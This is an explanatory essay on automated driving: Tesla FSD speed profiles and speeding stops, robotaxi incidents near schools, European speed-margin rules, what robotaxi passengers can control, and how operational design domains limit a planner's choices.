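- Sloth drives under the speed limit;
- Chill keeps to slower lanes and seldom changes lane;
- Standard drives at "normal speed" and matches the flow of traffic;
- Hurry drives faster and changes lane more often;
- Mad Max drives faster than Hurry, again with more lane changes.

The Sloth profile arrived with version 14.1 and Mad Max with 14.1.2, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026). Sloth is the default for new owners, so Tesla starts them off below the speed limit. Once a driver picks another profile, the car keeps it for later trips.

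SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* dates the loss of the offset to July 2026, but owners of newer cars had lost the setting nine months earlier. The later date probably comes from confusion with older cars, which Tesla began sending a reduced version 14 at the end of June 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 'Lite' Release Notes* (2026). The notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.20.5.1* contain the same line about the scroll wheel.

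Many Tesla owners want to be able to set their own maximum speed again. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, has refused, calling a speed cap set by the user an "anti-pattern", a programmer's word for a common solution that does more harm than good. He would rather make the software better at matching what each driver likes. That might work one day, but for now the speed profiles keep changing. *特斯拉确认不会恢复 FSD 用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes owners who find the Standard profile too fast after an update and others whose cars drive below the limit in Mad Max. Tesla can change how fast Standard drives by retraining the software, whereas an offset of 10 percent means the same thing after an update.

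### Two drivers pulled over

In July 2026, police in Quebec stopped Fred Lambert, the editor of the electric-car site Electrek, for driving at up to 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, less than two minutes after he switched on FSD. Lambert writes in Electrek's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' got me a speeding ticket* (2026) that he had selected the Standard profile. His dashcam video shows that FSD was on and that he was not pressing the accelerator, but it does not show the profile, so the only evidence for that setting is his own account.

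Lambert's car was about 17 miles per hour over the limit. In a test described in Larry's World's *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, Standard also exceeded the limit, but by 5 to 10 miles per hour, and only Sloth stayed within it.

A few weeks later, in August, police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla travelling at 64 miles per hour in a 45 zone. The driver said he had not been driving, because the car's assistance system was on, and demanded to see a supervisor. Electrek's *Watch Tesla driver plea with police after FSD drove 64 mph* quotes the police department's response, published with a video of the stop: "Driver assistance technology does not replace the driver." The department held him legally responsible for operating the car safely, whatever system was engaged.

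Lambert accepts that too. He did not bring up the software with the officer, and he has said the ticket is his. He objects that Tesla holds him responsible for the speed after removing the offset setting he used to control it. With that setting, he would have capped the car at 15 km/h over the limit, or 65 km/h on that road. He would still have been speeding, but by less, and the speed would clearly have been his choice. He thinks the police there generally tolerate driving that far over the limit.

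### Answering for a speed you did not set

The argument for the drivers is that people should not be held responsible for what they cannot control, a principle most people accept. A driver using FSD cannot tell the car to drive at 50, so by this argument he should not be held responsible when it drives at 78.

The usual reply is that he can brake, switch the system off or choose Sloth, and that is enough to settle who was responsible for the speed in both traffic stops. A driver can control a car's speed without having set it. If gravity brings a car up to 78 km/h on a long hill, the driver still gets the ticket, because she was supposed to watch the speedometer and brake. Speeding also leaves more time to react than a sudden swerve does. At a brisk acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, a car takes about four seconds to go from 50 to 78 km/h, and then it has to stay at that speed until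 someone notices.

Tesla relies on the same reply. In its August 2026 release notes (Tessie, *Version 2026.15.7*, 2026), Tesla warns that the speed FSD determines may differ from the limit, and that the driver "is responsible for controlling the vehicle speed at all times". This sentence was not in the October 2025 version of the same passage.

But the reply is weaker against Lambert's actual complaint. Braking only corrects the speed after the car has begun to go too fast, and the driver may have to brake again each time the limit changes. No profile is designed to drive at the limit, because Sloth drives under it and the others may exceed it. One owner, posting on a Cybertruck forum as browncowboy, reports that a separate speed cap still works with version 14, but only at 50 miles per hour (about 80 km/h) or above, which would not have helped Lambert on a 50 km/h road. Lambert says that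 the built-in speed limit now only produces a warning.

It also matters when an update changes how fast a profile drives. A driver may have learned that Standard goes a little over the limit, accepted that, and then found it going much faster after an overnight update. She still has to notice and brake, but she did not agree to the new speed in any useful sense when she chose the profile months before.

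The driver should therefore be held accountable for the car's speed, and Tesla for designing a product in which driving at the speed limit takes more effort than exceeding it. Both can be at fault, so holding Tesla accountable for the design does not reduce the driver's responsibility for speeding.

The driver would have a much stronger case if the car had sped in the Sloth profile after misreading a sign. She would have picked the only profile that Tesla describes as staying under the limit, and the speeding would have come only from the software. Even then, she would be expected to notice the car going 78 in a 50 zone, though perhaps not 34 in a 30 zone.

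### When nobody can brake

None of these replies works for a robotaxi. The passenger has no duty to watch the speedometer, and she cannot brake in Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The companies behind the car have chosen its speed, so the question is whether they chose well.

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi struck a child outside her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but cannot issue regulations. Five cars were queuing at a junction. The girl got out of the last one by the right-rear door and crossed quickly between it and the car ahead, into the path of the Waymo vehicle, which was approaching at 17 miles per hour. It braked but hit her with its front right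 corner. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

Waymo presented the collision as evidence in its favour. In a statement quoted in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), the company says that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 to under 6 miles per hour before contact. According to Waymo's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. If both figures are right, the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at 14, because a moving car's energy rises with the square of its speed.

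Both figures come from Waymo, and the comparison assumes that a human driver would have been going 17 miles per hour beside a queue of cars outside a school. It covers only how fast that driver would have reacted. A careful parent might have been going slower before the girl appeared.

If the car had approached about one mile per hour slower, it might have avoided hitting her. Suppose it braked at a steady rate from 17 miles per hour and had just slowed to 6 when it reached her. Over the same braking distance, a car that started at a little under 16 would have stopped completely, because 17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is 15.9. This estimate is rough, since a slower car would also have reached that spot at a different moment. Braking that hard takes good sensors and quick software, but a developer can lower the approach speed just by deciding that a school at drop-off time calls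 for it.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation that covers this earlier choice. The agency is examining the car's "intended behavior in school zones and neighboring areas", especially at drop-off and pick-up times, including whether the car keeps to posted speed limits. NHTSA wants to know what Waymo designed the car to do near a school, as well as how well it braked.

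Tesla's driverless cars have raised a simpler worry, that they speed near schools. In June 2025, within days of the service's launch in Austin, NHTSA contacted Tesla about a video that appeared to show one of the cars speeding, according to Carrier Management (2025). On September 23, 2026, the agency received a petition alleging that Tesla robotaxis speed in active school zones, and on October 9 it opened file DP26010 to consider the petition. NHTSA estimates that the fleet concerned has about 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*.

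The evidence so far is thin. The petitioner supplied three videos from social media, and NHTSA lists four incidents, with no crashes or injuries. Opening the file is not a formal defect investigation and does not imply that Tesla has broken any rule (La Opinión, *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares*, 2026). NHTSA has until about January 21, 2027 to grant or deny the petition. Granting it would open a formal investigation, which could lead to a recall.

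### Traffic flow or the number on the sign

Nobody defends speeding past a school, but on other roads many people think an automated car should roughly match the speed of the cars around it. Lambert writes that nobody wants a robot doing exactly 50 while the rest of the traffic does 60. Teslarati observes that American drivers often treat the limit as a minimum. A car much slower than the traffic around it invites tailgating and overtaking, and some of the experts whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed worried about the risks of a slow queue for the same reason. The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, also cited safety and traffic flow when explaining why the European version of Tesla's system could exceed the limit.

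The Swedish Transport Administration takes the opposite view. In a letter of April 30, 2026, reported by Claims Journal (2026), the agency asked the EU not to approve FSD unless Tesla removed the system's ability to exceed speed limits. It argued that letting automated systems speed systematically "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits" of automation. The speeding is systematic because a developer who writes it into a profile decides for every car that uses that profile, not just for one car on one day as a driver does.

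Matching the flow is also somewhat circular, because the flow is made up of other cars. If more of them take their speed from their neighbours, fewer are left to bring the speed down. Cars that keep to the limit could slow everyone behind them, which drivers dislike but a road safety agency might want.

The physics favours the strict side in towns. In an example with illustrative values, a child steps into a 30 km/h street 13.3 metres ahead of a car, which starts to brake after one second and then slows at 7 metres per second squared.

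| Speed when the child appears | Speed on reaching the child |
|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0 |
| 33 km/h (10 percent over) | about 18 km/h |
| 45 km/h (50 percent over) | about 43 km/h |

The car at 45 has barely begun to brake when it reaches the child. Even driving 10 percent over the limit turns a stop into a collision, because the car travels further before the brakes act and then needs more distance to stop. A faster reaction would help at every speed, and the car at 33 would also stop in time if the child were slightly further away. But the table shows why a margin that seems small on a motorway is harder to defend on a residential street.

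Traffic flow is a better argument for exceeding the speed limit on a motorway, where a slow car is surrounded by other cars and a difference in speed is itself a hazard. It has little bearing on a street where the people at risk are on foot. A developer who accepts both points could allow a margin above the limit on some roads and none on others, instead of applying a single percentage to every road.

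Evidence about the systems themselves is scarcer. CBS News' *Tesla owners approved to use self-driving features in Netherlands* quotes the RDW's view that correct use of Tesla's system "makes a positive contribution to road safety". The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, disputes this in a letter to ministers. It says independent research has found no evidence that assisted driving of this kind adds safety beyond the crash-avoidance technology that EU law already requires, and that the system is designed to allow settings that help a driver speed.

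According to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*, the Dutch authorities said in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometres with the system "without any relevant incidents". That is encouraging, but how encouraging depends on what counts as relevant. The distance, about 15 million miles, is also a two-thousandth of what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated a car would need to drive to demonstrate a very low death rate.

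### Ten percent in Europe

Tesla drivers in Europe have kept control over how far their car goes over the speed limit. According to Tesla's European manual, the driver sets a "Speed Offset" as a fixed percentage. Until autumn 2026, drivers could set it as high as 50 percent, which let the car go 150 km/h on a 100 km/h road or 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone.

Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that Tesla asked to lower the maximum speed margin from 50 to 10 percent, and that the RDW announced its approval on November 3. Lautier explains in *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h* that the German transport ministry had made such a cap and a new name conditions of its support. The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Sweden still wants no margin. France objects to speeding in towns, and a Belgian pedestrian safety group had found the system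 speeding on 55 percent of the 30 km/h stretches it tested.

The margin now returns to zero every time the car starts, according to UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe*, and this less noticed change may matter as much as the cap. A European driver who wants to exceed the limit has to choose to do so on each trip, and can exceed it by a tenth at most. In the US, Hurry stays selected from one week to the next, so an American driver stopped for speeding may not have decided to speed that day, whereas a European driver clearly has.

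The EU has not yet decided whether this is enough. The RDW's approval of April 10, 2026 applies in the Netherlands, and twelve EU countries have recognised it, according to Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*. EU-wide approval requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The deciding committee of national experts met in June and October without voting. As of December 2, it had listed a possible vote for December 15, and the European Commission said that everyone involved still thought more technical changes were needed. If the committee rejects the system, the existing national approvals lapse after six months.

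## What can a passenger decide besides the destination?

A robotaxi passenger cannot control the car's speed, but she can change the trip after it has begun. She can open a door herself. She can also enter a new destination, ask the car to stop or call the company's staff, but these are requests, and software or staff decide when and how to carry them out.

### What each request triggers

Riders in Waymo's cars and Tesla's two-seat robotaxi can change their destination in the app (Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs*; Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide*, 2026). Waymo's riders can also add up to four stops. The app shows them a new price whenever they add a stop or change the destination (Waymo's *Announcements*). Waymo's riders can't use a drive-through or send the car to collect a friend before they get in themselves (Waymo's *At a glance*).

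Waymo's software, not the passenger, picks the route and may change it on the way, for example to avoid a busy junction. Waymo bases the fare on the most direct route, so a detour takes longer but doesn't raise the fare.

She has slightly more influence over where the car stops. The software chooses the exact spot, which Waymo says may differ from the one she asked for because of parked cars, construction or no-stopping rules. She can ask in advance for less walking, using a setting described in Waymo's *Accessibility features*. On arrival she can press "Pull ahead" to have the car look for another place nearby, but she can't make it take a particular gap.

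The companies differ most in how they handle a request to stop early. The table draws on the Waymo and Tesla pages already mentioned, Waymo's *In-car features*, and Zoox's *Rider Manual*.

| Request | What it triggers | What may delay or prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Pull over | Waymo: the car looks for a safe spot, and staff may call to check on the rider. Zoox: staff speak to the rider to confirm, then the car pulls over. Tesla: the car stops at the roadside and staff may call | All three companies put a safe place ahead of a quick stop, and Tesla warns of a longer wait on highways |
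| Call support | A conversation with the company's staff | Zoox warns of a brief delay, and its emergency button does not call 911 |
| Open a door | Zoox: the kerbside doors open. Tesla: the chosen door opens | Zoox's car must be parked in a safe place. Tesla's door stays shut if the car detects an obstruction, unless the rider holds the button down |
| Pull the emergency door lever fully | Tesla: the door opens and the car stops in its lane | At high speed the car may pull over instead |

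SAE International's J3016 allows that passengers in a vehicle without driver controls may be able to demand a stop, perhaps with an emergency lever. SAE International expects the system to respond either by reaching a minimal risk condition (a stable, stopped state, for instance on the road shoulder) or by stopping in its path. J3016 discusses delay for a different request, when a user asks to take over the driving. For example, a car in a fast convoy with small gaps may leave the convoy before it hands over control. A Cybercab passenger can never take over, because the car has no steering wheel.

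Stopping in the path is faster and stopping on the shoulder is usually safer, so it makes sense for Tesla to offer both. But its instructions are confusing and give a frightened passenger a lot to remember. One page of the guide reserves the Stop button on the ceiling for emergencies, while another lists it with the ordinary ways to end a ride when there is no immediate danger. A full pull on the door lever also stops the ride, but a light pull doesn't.

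Passengers can also misjudge what they are able to do. InsideEVs' *‘Poor Dude': L.A. Man Spots Someone ‘Trapped’ Inside a Waymo* describes riders who believed the car had locked them in. Waymo replied that they had pressed "pull over" themselves and could have got out safely at any time. Other passengers stop a car without meaning to by leaving a door open, because a Waymo car can't drive on while a door is ajar. *Waymo turns to humans to close robotaxi doors to keep vehicles moving* (Min, 2026) reports that the company pays gig workers to shut these doors.

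### When the car keeps circling

In January 2025, news outlets reported that a Waymo car taking Mike Johns to Phoenix airport had driven in circles around a car park. According to Fortune (2025), a support agent spoke to him over the car's speakers but could do little to stop it. The accounts differ on how it ended. In ABC13's *Man's ride to airport takes turn after Waymo gets stuck* (2025), Johns says he worked out a fix, whereas *Waymo passenger nearly misses his flight after car drives in circles* reports that Waymo's staff pulled the car over remotely after about eight loops. Waymo said the delay lasted five minutes and refunded the fare, and Johns caught his flight.

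The software had the right destination but a bad route, and a passenger can't change the route. Pulling over would have ended the circling but left Johns in a car park with a plane to catch. Entering a different destination might have made the software plan a new route. Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH* describes a similar case, in which a robotaxi circled a hotel five times while a Tesla support worker asked the passenger whether he could change the destination on the screen. The support worker may have had the same idea. A "plan another route" button would be a modest addition with little risk, since the planner would still choose the roads.

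The conflict is harder when people outside the car cause it. Suppose two men step in front of a robotaxi at night, bang on the bonnet and refuse to move. The passenger wants to leave, but the planner will not drive at pedestrians, and the men know it. A human driver might edge forward until they moved. If the passenger could order the car to do that, she could order it to threaten anyone, including a police officer or a man who had fallen in the road. It would be better to let her ask the car to get away, so that the planner could reverse or turn round if it had a clear path that didn't lead towards anyone.

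The passenger may also notice a danger that the software has missed. On July 4, 2026, at least one Waymo car near the Golden Gate Bridge reportedly drove over an exploding firework with two passengers inside. The riders said they smelled smoke coming from the car and got out at the next junction, according to Popular Science. Waymo normally wants riders to stay in the car with their seat belts fastened, but it makes an exception for an urgent need to exit, and smoke surely qualifies. Cameras can't smell smoke, which is a good reason to let passengers end a ride without first convincing anyone of the danger.

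### Ordering the car to break a rule

It is less clear that a passenger should be able to order the car to break a traffic rule in an emergency. Suppose she has chest pain at three in the morning and the car is waiting at a red light on an empty road. Many human drivers would go through, and few people would blame them. She also has information about her pain that the planner lacks. The principles Suryana and colleagues propose would let a car break a rule for a good practical reason if it fully maintained safety, and a possible heart attack is a better reason than getting past a slow cyclist.

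The safety argument against it is that it puts other people at risk, and they expect cars to stop at red lights. The time saved is also often small. Driving five kilometres to hospital at 60 km/h instead of 50 saves one minute.

Passengers could also abuse an option to run red lights in an emergency. Someone late for a train would be tempted to claim chest pain, and a robber might use it to escape. Companies already worry about misuse of buttons that do much less. The German ride service MOIA may exclude people from its test rides for pressing the SOS/Stop button without a real emergency, according to its page *In urgent cases, you can reach the fleet control center*. Support staff could question the passenger first, as Zoox's staff do before a pull-over, but that might take longer than waiting for the light to change.

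Ranking the rules, as in Censi and colleagues' rulebooks, allows a compromise in which an emergency request suspends low-ranked rules, such as a ban on stopping in a bus lane, but not the rules against collisions. The passenger with chest pain would probably gain more from a button that changed the destination to the nearest emergency department and alerted staff to call ahead. Pressing it would break no rule, so a false alarm would mostly waste time.

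### Who may set the destination?

The account holder sets the destination, and Waymo requires her to ride along and stay with her guests for the whole trip. She may not request a car for someone else. This prevents a parent from sending a six-year-old to school alone, but also from sending a tired grandfather home.

Waymo says that people aged 13 to 17 can travel alone in eight areas of the US, using an account linked to a guardian's. The guardian gives permission for trips in general, and the teenager chooses each destination. The guardian gets the receipts but can follow a trip as it happens only if the teenager shares it.

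None of the eight areas is in California, where some parents let their teenagers ride alone anyway. In Mass Transit's *Parents are letting teens ride in Waymos without an adult*, a mother says her 14-year-old daughter in California hails a robotaxi about once a week. Waymo's staff sometimes check riders' ages. In Motor1's *Woman Gets In A Waymo—Then The Car Starts Interrogating Her*, a voice in the car asks a rider whether she is over 18 and the account holder, and apparently takes her word for both. A minor could presumably pass the same check by lying.

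A second passenger usually has less say over the destination but can still stop the car. In a Cybercab, the account holder changes the destination through the app on their phone, while either passenger can touch "Pull Over" on the screen or press the Stop button. This division is sensible because being driven somewhere against your will is worse than arriving late. Anyone on board should be able to end the ride, whoever is paying, even though this means a drunk friend can end it too.

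The fleet operator has the widest authority, because it decides which destinations the app accepts and can end a trip that has started. Zoox, for instance, may end a trip if a passenger refuses to wear a seat belt. Waymo also programs its cars to pull over or stop in the road when the software determines that this is safest.

### Telling the planner to hurry

Google's AI assistant, Gemini, reached Waymo's Ojai robotaxis in August 2026, according to Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026). Passengers can ask it to turn up the air conditioning or talk about a monument outside. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) explains that Gemini can also pass on a request to pull over, but has no other control over the car's movement or route and no access to real-time driving data.

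A developer could connect speech to the planner more closely, by turning a sentence into a constraint, a new weight or a path.

"Stay behind the truck" works naturally as a constraint. The software matches "the truck" to one of the vehicles it has detected, and the planner rejects any path that overtakes it. This can go wrong even if the software transcribes every word correctly. There may be two trucks, or the passenger may have meant "until the roadworks end" while the car follows the truck to a warehouse. The planner must also put traffic law above the instruction, so that the car doesn't follow the truck through a red light.

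"Hurry" works better as a new weight in the cost function because it doesn't specify a manoeuvre. In the invented cyclist example, the car waited when the penalty for crossing the solid line was 20. The table shows what happens if "hurry" multiplies the cost of delay.

| Cost of each second of delay | Wait | Squeeze past | Cross the line | The car's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 21 | 42 | 25 | Wait |
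| 2 | 41 | 44 | 28 | Cross the line |
| 20 | 401 | 80 | 82 | Squeeze past |

The passenger's one word makes the car cross a solid line if the developer has set the multiplier at 2, and pass dangerously close to a cyclist if it is set at 20, even though she mentioned neither the line nor the cyclist. The developer should therefore cap the multiplier and make the cyclist's clearance a hard limit outside the formula, so that no amount of hurry can reduce it.

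In the third design, a neural network takes in the sentence and the camera images and produces a path directly. It can learn from recorded driving paired with instructions, so developers don't have to list every possible request in advance. But this design has no multiplier for them to cap, and the network may carry out an instruction it should reject or fail to carry out a good one.

In the *CausalDriveBench* experiments, contradictory explanations barely changed the paths of driving models that had their usual inputs. This gives some reason to worry that such models might ignore a passenger's instructions, but it doesn't prove that they would, because the explanations weren't orders from passengers. The result also means that a car could answer "slowing down" and continue at the same speed.

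A fair test of a planner that takes instructions would score safe and unsafe requests separately. A car that obeyed every instruction, even "drive on the pavement", would get full marks if the test included only safe requests, as would a car that ignored every instruction if the test included only unsafe ones.

### Choosing whom the car protects

Some philosophers and lawyers have considered letting people choose how much the car values its passengers' lives compared with other people's. *The Ethical Knob* (2017), by Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor, proposes a control for this, with settings that range from altruistic through impartial to egoistic.

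In an invented example, a car can swerve into a barrier, with a 3 percent chance of killing its passenger, or brake in a straight line, with a 5 percent chance of killing a pedestrian. A car that weighs both lives equally swerves, because 3 is less than 5. If the passenger has made her own life count double, swerving scores 6 against 5 for braking, so the car brakes.

The argument for the knob is that people disagree about how much they must sacrifice for strangers. A human driver decides this for herself, but in a preset car the manufacturer decides it for her.

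In *Autonomous Cars* (2017), Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue for one mandatory setting. They think that letting people choose would lead to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for herself and everyone ends up worse off. To see how, suppose a woman is equally likely to face the barrier example as a passenger or as a pedestrian. The table gives her average risk of death when it happens.

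| Her car's setting | Everyone else is impartial | Everyone else is egoistic |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 1.5% | 4% |
| Egoistic | 0% | 2.5% |

A passenger is safer with the egoistic setting whatever the others choose. Because this is true of everyone, they all choose it and each faces a risk of 2.5 percent. A mandatory impartial setting would lower that risk to 1.5 percent.

This is a strong argument, but it depends on people being passengers and pedestrians about equally often. Someone who goes everywhere by car would be safer if every car had an egoistic setting, so she has no self-interested reason to accept the rule. She needs a moral reason, for example that pedestrians never agreed to bear her risk. The argument also doesn't rule out altruistic settings. If an owner travelling alone chooses to have her car protect strangers first, her choice harms nobody else, so the law could forbid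 favouring passengers without fixing a single setting for everyone.

A more practical objection to the knob is that it would affect ordinary trips. Cars rarely face a clear choice between two deaths, but they constantly choose how much room to leave cyclists. A planner that gave its passengers' safety extra weight would routinely leave cyclists a little less room. It is also unclear who would turn the knob in a robotaxi, since a passenger riding for ten minutes has a weak claim to decide how a company's car treats everyone on the street.

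### Answering for an instruction

A passenger is most clearly responsible for what she does directly. Opening a door into a cyclist's path was the second most common type of collision causing injury or death in San Francisco, according to city figures cited in Waymo's *Keeping riders and other road users safe with Safe Exit features* (2023). Waymo's cars use their sensors to warn riders when someone is approaching. A rider who sees the warning and opens the door anyway is to blame for the collision, although the company may share the blame if the car stopped in a bad place. A rider who pulls a Cybercab's emergency lever as a joke is likewise to blame if that causes the car behind to crash.

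More detailed spoken instructions shift less responsibility to the passenger than one might expect. "Overtake that cyclist now" comes much closer to specifying a manoeuvre than "take me to the station", but the passenger may not be able to see the oncoming traffic, and the planner still decides whether the gap is big enough. A taxi passenger who tells the driver to overtake deserves some blame if she knew it was dangerous and kept insisting, but the main fault lies with whoever could have refused. In a robotaxi, that is the company whose software accepted the order.

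"Hurry" shifts even less responsibility to the passenger, who can't know whether the developer has set the multiplier at 2 or 20. An owner who deliberately turned an ethical knob to "egoistic" would bear more responsibility, because she would know roughly what the setting did and whom it put at risk, even though she chose it long before the crash.

An agreement between a company and its customer can't decide who is to blame for hitting a third person. A 2024 version of Waymo's terms holds riders liable for any costs and damage that arise before they have ended the ride properly. Read literally, that could include a crash caused by the planner, but it more plausibly means unpaid fares and spills.

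An investigator should also check whether the instruction made any difference. If the planner scores candidate paths, she can rerun the decision without the word "hurry". If the car still squeezes past the cyclist, the instruction didn't cause that choice.

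## How do the conditions a system is designed for limit its decisions?

The operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to work, sets many of the limits on what a robotaxi's passenger can request and what its planner can choose. The developer defines the ODD long before anyone books a trip, and it can rule out a road that both the passenger and the planner would otherwise have chosen.

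### What the domain contains

In J3016, SAE International defines the operational design domain as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions can include the weather, the place, the time of day, and which road or traffic features must be present or absent. One example is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Another is a motorway feature that needs slow traffic, fair weather, good lane markings and no roadworks.

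Each feature has a single domain, which may contain many conditions. The feature works as designed only when all of them hold, so sunshine doesn't make up for missing lane markings. The domain is separate from the automation level, and an accurate description of a feature needs both. For example, an airport shuttle on an enclosed track can be Level 4 because its domain is so simple, while a Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather must handle much harder conditions. Level 5 has no domain limits, although SAE International expects even a Level 5 car to stop for a flooded road that no human could drive through.

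ISO (2023), the international standards body, sorts the conditions into three groups in its standard 34503. The limits in the last column are invented.

| Group | What it covers | A possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Things that stay in place, such as road types, lanes, signs, surfaces, junctions and temporary structures | No motorways |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, particles in the air, light and data connections | No rain above 10 mm an hour |
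| Dynamic elements | Other road users, and the car itself | No faster than 60 km/h |

Traffic lights count as scenery because they stay in place, even though their signals change. Other researchers group conditions differently. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a scheme with separate categories for digital infrastructure and the vehicle's own capabilities.

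ISO accepts that no practical definition of a car's operating conditions will cover everything the car may meet, so each definition needs a rule for conditions it doesn't mention. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) distinguishes permissive definitions, which generally include everything they don't exclude, from restrictive ones, which include only what they list. If the developer didn't think of wildfire smoke, the car can drive into it under a permissive definition but not under a restrictive one.

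### Geofences, permits and laws

A system's domain includes conditions such as weather as well as location, so a car can leave its domain without moving if fog comes down while it waits at a red light. People often call the domain a geofence, but a geofence marks only its geographic boundary.

A permit is an authority's permission to run the cars. It may allow less than the design does, for example by keeping a system built for motorways off them, or it may set a condition unrelated to the design, like the yearly cap on Zoox's robotaxis. Traffic law applies both inside and outside the design domain, so a system designed for 120 km/h still has to obey a limit of 100.

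The manufacturer defines the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work. SAE International notes that revenue and risk management can shape this domain, as well as technical limits. Authorities then restrict where the system may run, so a car with one domain can be permitted on different roads in different places. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping, allows the feature only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and a physical barrier separates opposing traffic. Under Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles, a federal agency approves the vehicle and a state authority approves the area where it will run. The US has a patchwork of 34 state laws, according to Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026).

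ISO has a separate term, the target operational domain, for the conditions where a company intends to run its cars. If a city gets snow every January and the system isn't designed for snow, the company needs a plan for that month.

### Eighteen minutes or thirty-one

In an invented example, a passenger books a robotaxi across town. The fastest route takes 18 minutes by motorway, but the developer designed the system only for city streets, where the best route takes 31 minutes.

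The planner never compares the 18-minute motorway route with the 31-minute alternative, because the operator's software has already deleted the motorway from the road graph. If the operator had added a 10-minute penalty instead, the planner would have counted the motorway route as 28 minutes and chosen it. With the motorway deleted, the car takes the 31-minute route even if the passenger says "hurry".

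Twelve minutes into the trip, it starts to rain. The developer has capped the car's speed in rain at 40 km/h instead of 50. If the rest of the trip slows in proportion, the remaining 19 minutes become almost 24. When the rain then exceeds the domain's limit of 10 mm an hour, the car is outside its domain and has to begin its fallback, even though the same street was inside the domain a minute earlier. The system also won't engage for new trips in that part of town until the rain eases.

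| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| To travel, knowing it would take 31 minutes | Passenger, when booking |
| To stay off the motorway | Developer, when designing the system |
| To take these streets rather than others | Planner, from the roads left in the graph |
| To drive no faster than 40 km/h in rain | Developer, when designing the system |
| To slow to 25 km/h beside a bus stop | Planner, on the spot |
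| To treat 10 mm an hour as too much | Developer, when designing the system |
| To judge that the rain had reached 10 mm | Monitoring software, or the operator's staff using weather data |

The passenger may never learn that an 18-minute route existed. If the app displayed "31 minutes, motorway not available", she could call an ordinary taxi instead, and the company would lose little except some fares. She also can't tell why the motorway is unavailable. The reason could be the technology, a permit or a business decision, and a different person would be accountable for each.

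The slower route is not automatically safer either. Keeping off the motorway avoids mistakes at high speed, but it sends the car past more junctions, pedestrians and cyclists. The developer has decided which risks to take on behalf of people on both roads.

Waymo's service has similar limits. According to Google's *Freeway routes*, only some riders can take motorway trips, so two people making the same journey at the same time may get different routes. The software can also take a car off the motorway during a trip if conditions require it. Riders can preview the route and arrival time before they book.

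Waymo has also tightened its cars' operating limits because of flooding. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo narrowed its "approved scope of operation" with weather controls and map changes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed to recall 3,791 vehicles. Since the car had detected the water, the main problem was its decision to drive on, not its sensors. Until Waymo could fix that problem, it kept its cars away from times and places where they might face the same decision.

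### Leaving the boundary to the driver

Under J3016's definitions, a Level 3 or 4 system enforces its own operational design domain, the set of conditions it is designed for. A supervised system also has a domain, but J3016 does not require the car to enforce it.

Two deaths in Florida led to a dispute over whether automated systems should be restricted to the conditions they were designed for. In May 2016, a Tesla drove under a lorry crossing a highway near Williston while using Autopilot, which controls steering and speed under the driver's supervision. Tesla had designed Autopilot's steering for motorways with no cross traffic, but drivers could also use it elsewhere. In 2017, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) find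 a way to verify that they did. In March 2019, another Tesla driver using Autopilot died in a similar crash with a lorry crossing a highway in Delray Beach.

Tesla told NTSB investigators that limits of this kind did not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment. Under J3016, the driver does decide when to engage a Level 2 feature, but the feature still has a limited operational design domain.

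Tesla's position has practical merit because a driver can see roadworks that are missing from the map, and a strict lockout would forbid some quiet, straight roads that are no harder than a motorway. But to judge whether a road is suitable, she also has to know what the software handles badly. She can see lorries crossing the highway without knowing that the system may fail to brake for them, and the developer is far better placed to find that out.

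A lockout is also feasible, since other companies use one. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise work only on roads mapped in advance, according to a summary from Senator Ed Markey's office quoted in Briefly's *Tesla would have to rein in FSD under new Democratic bill*. Tesla's FSD works on almost any road.

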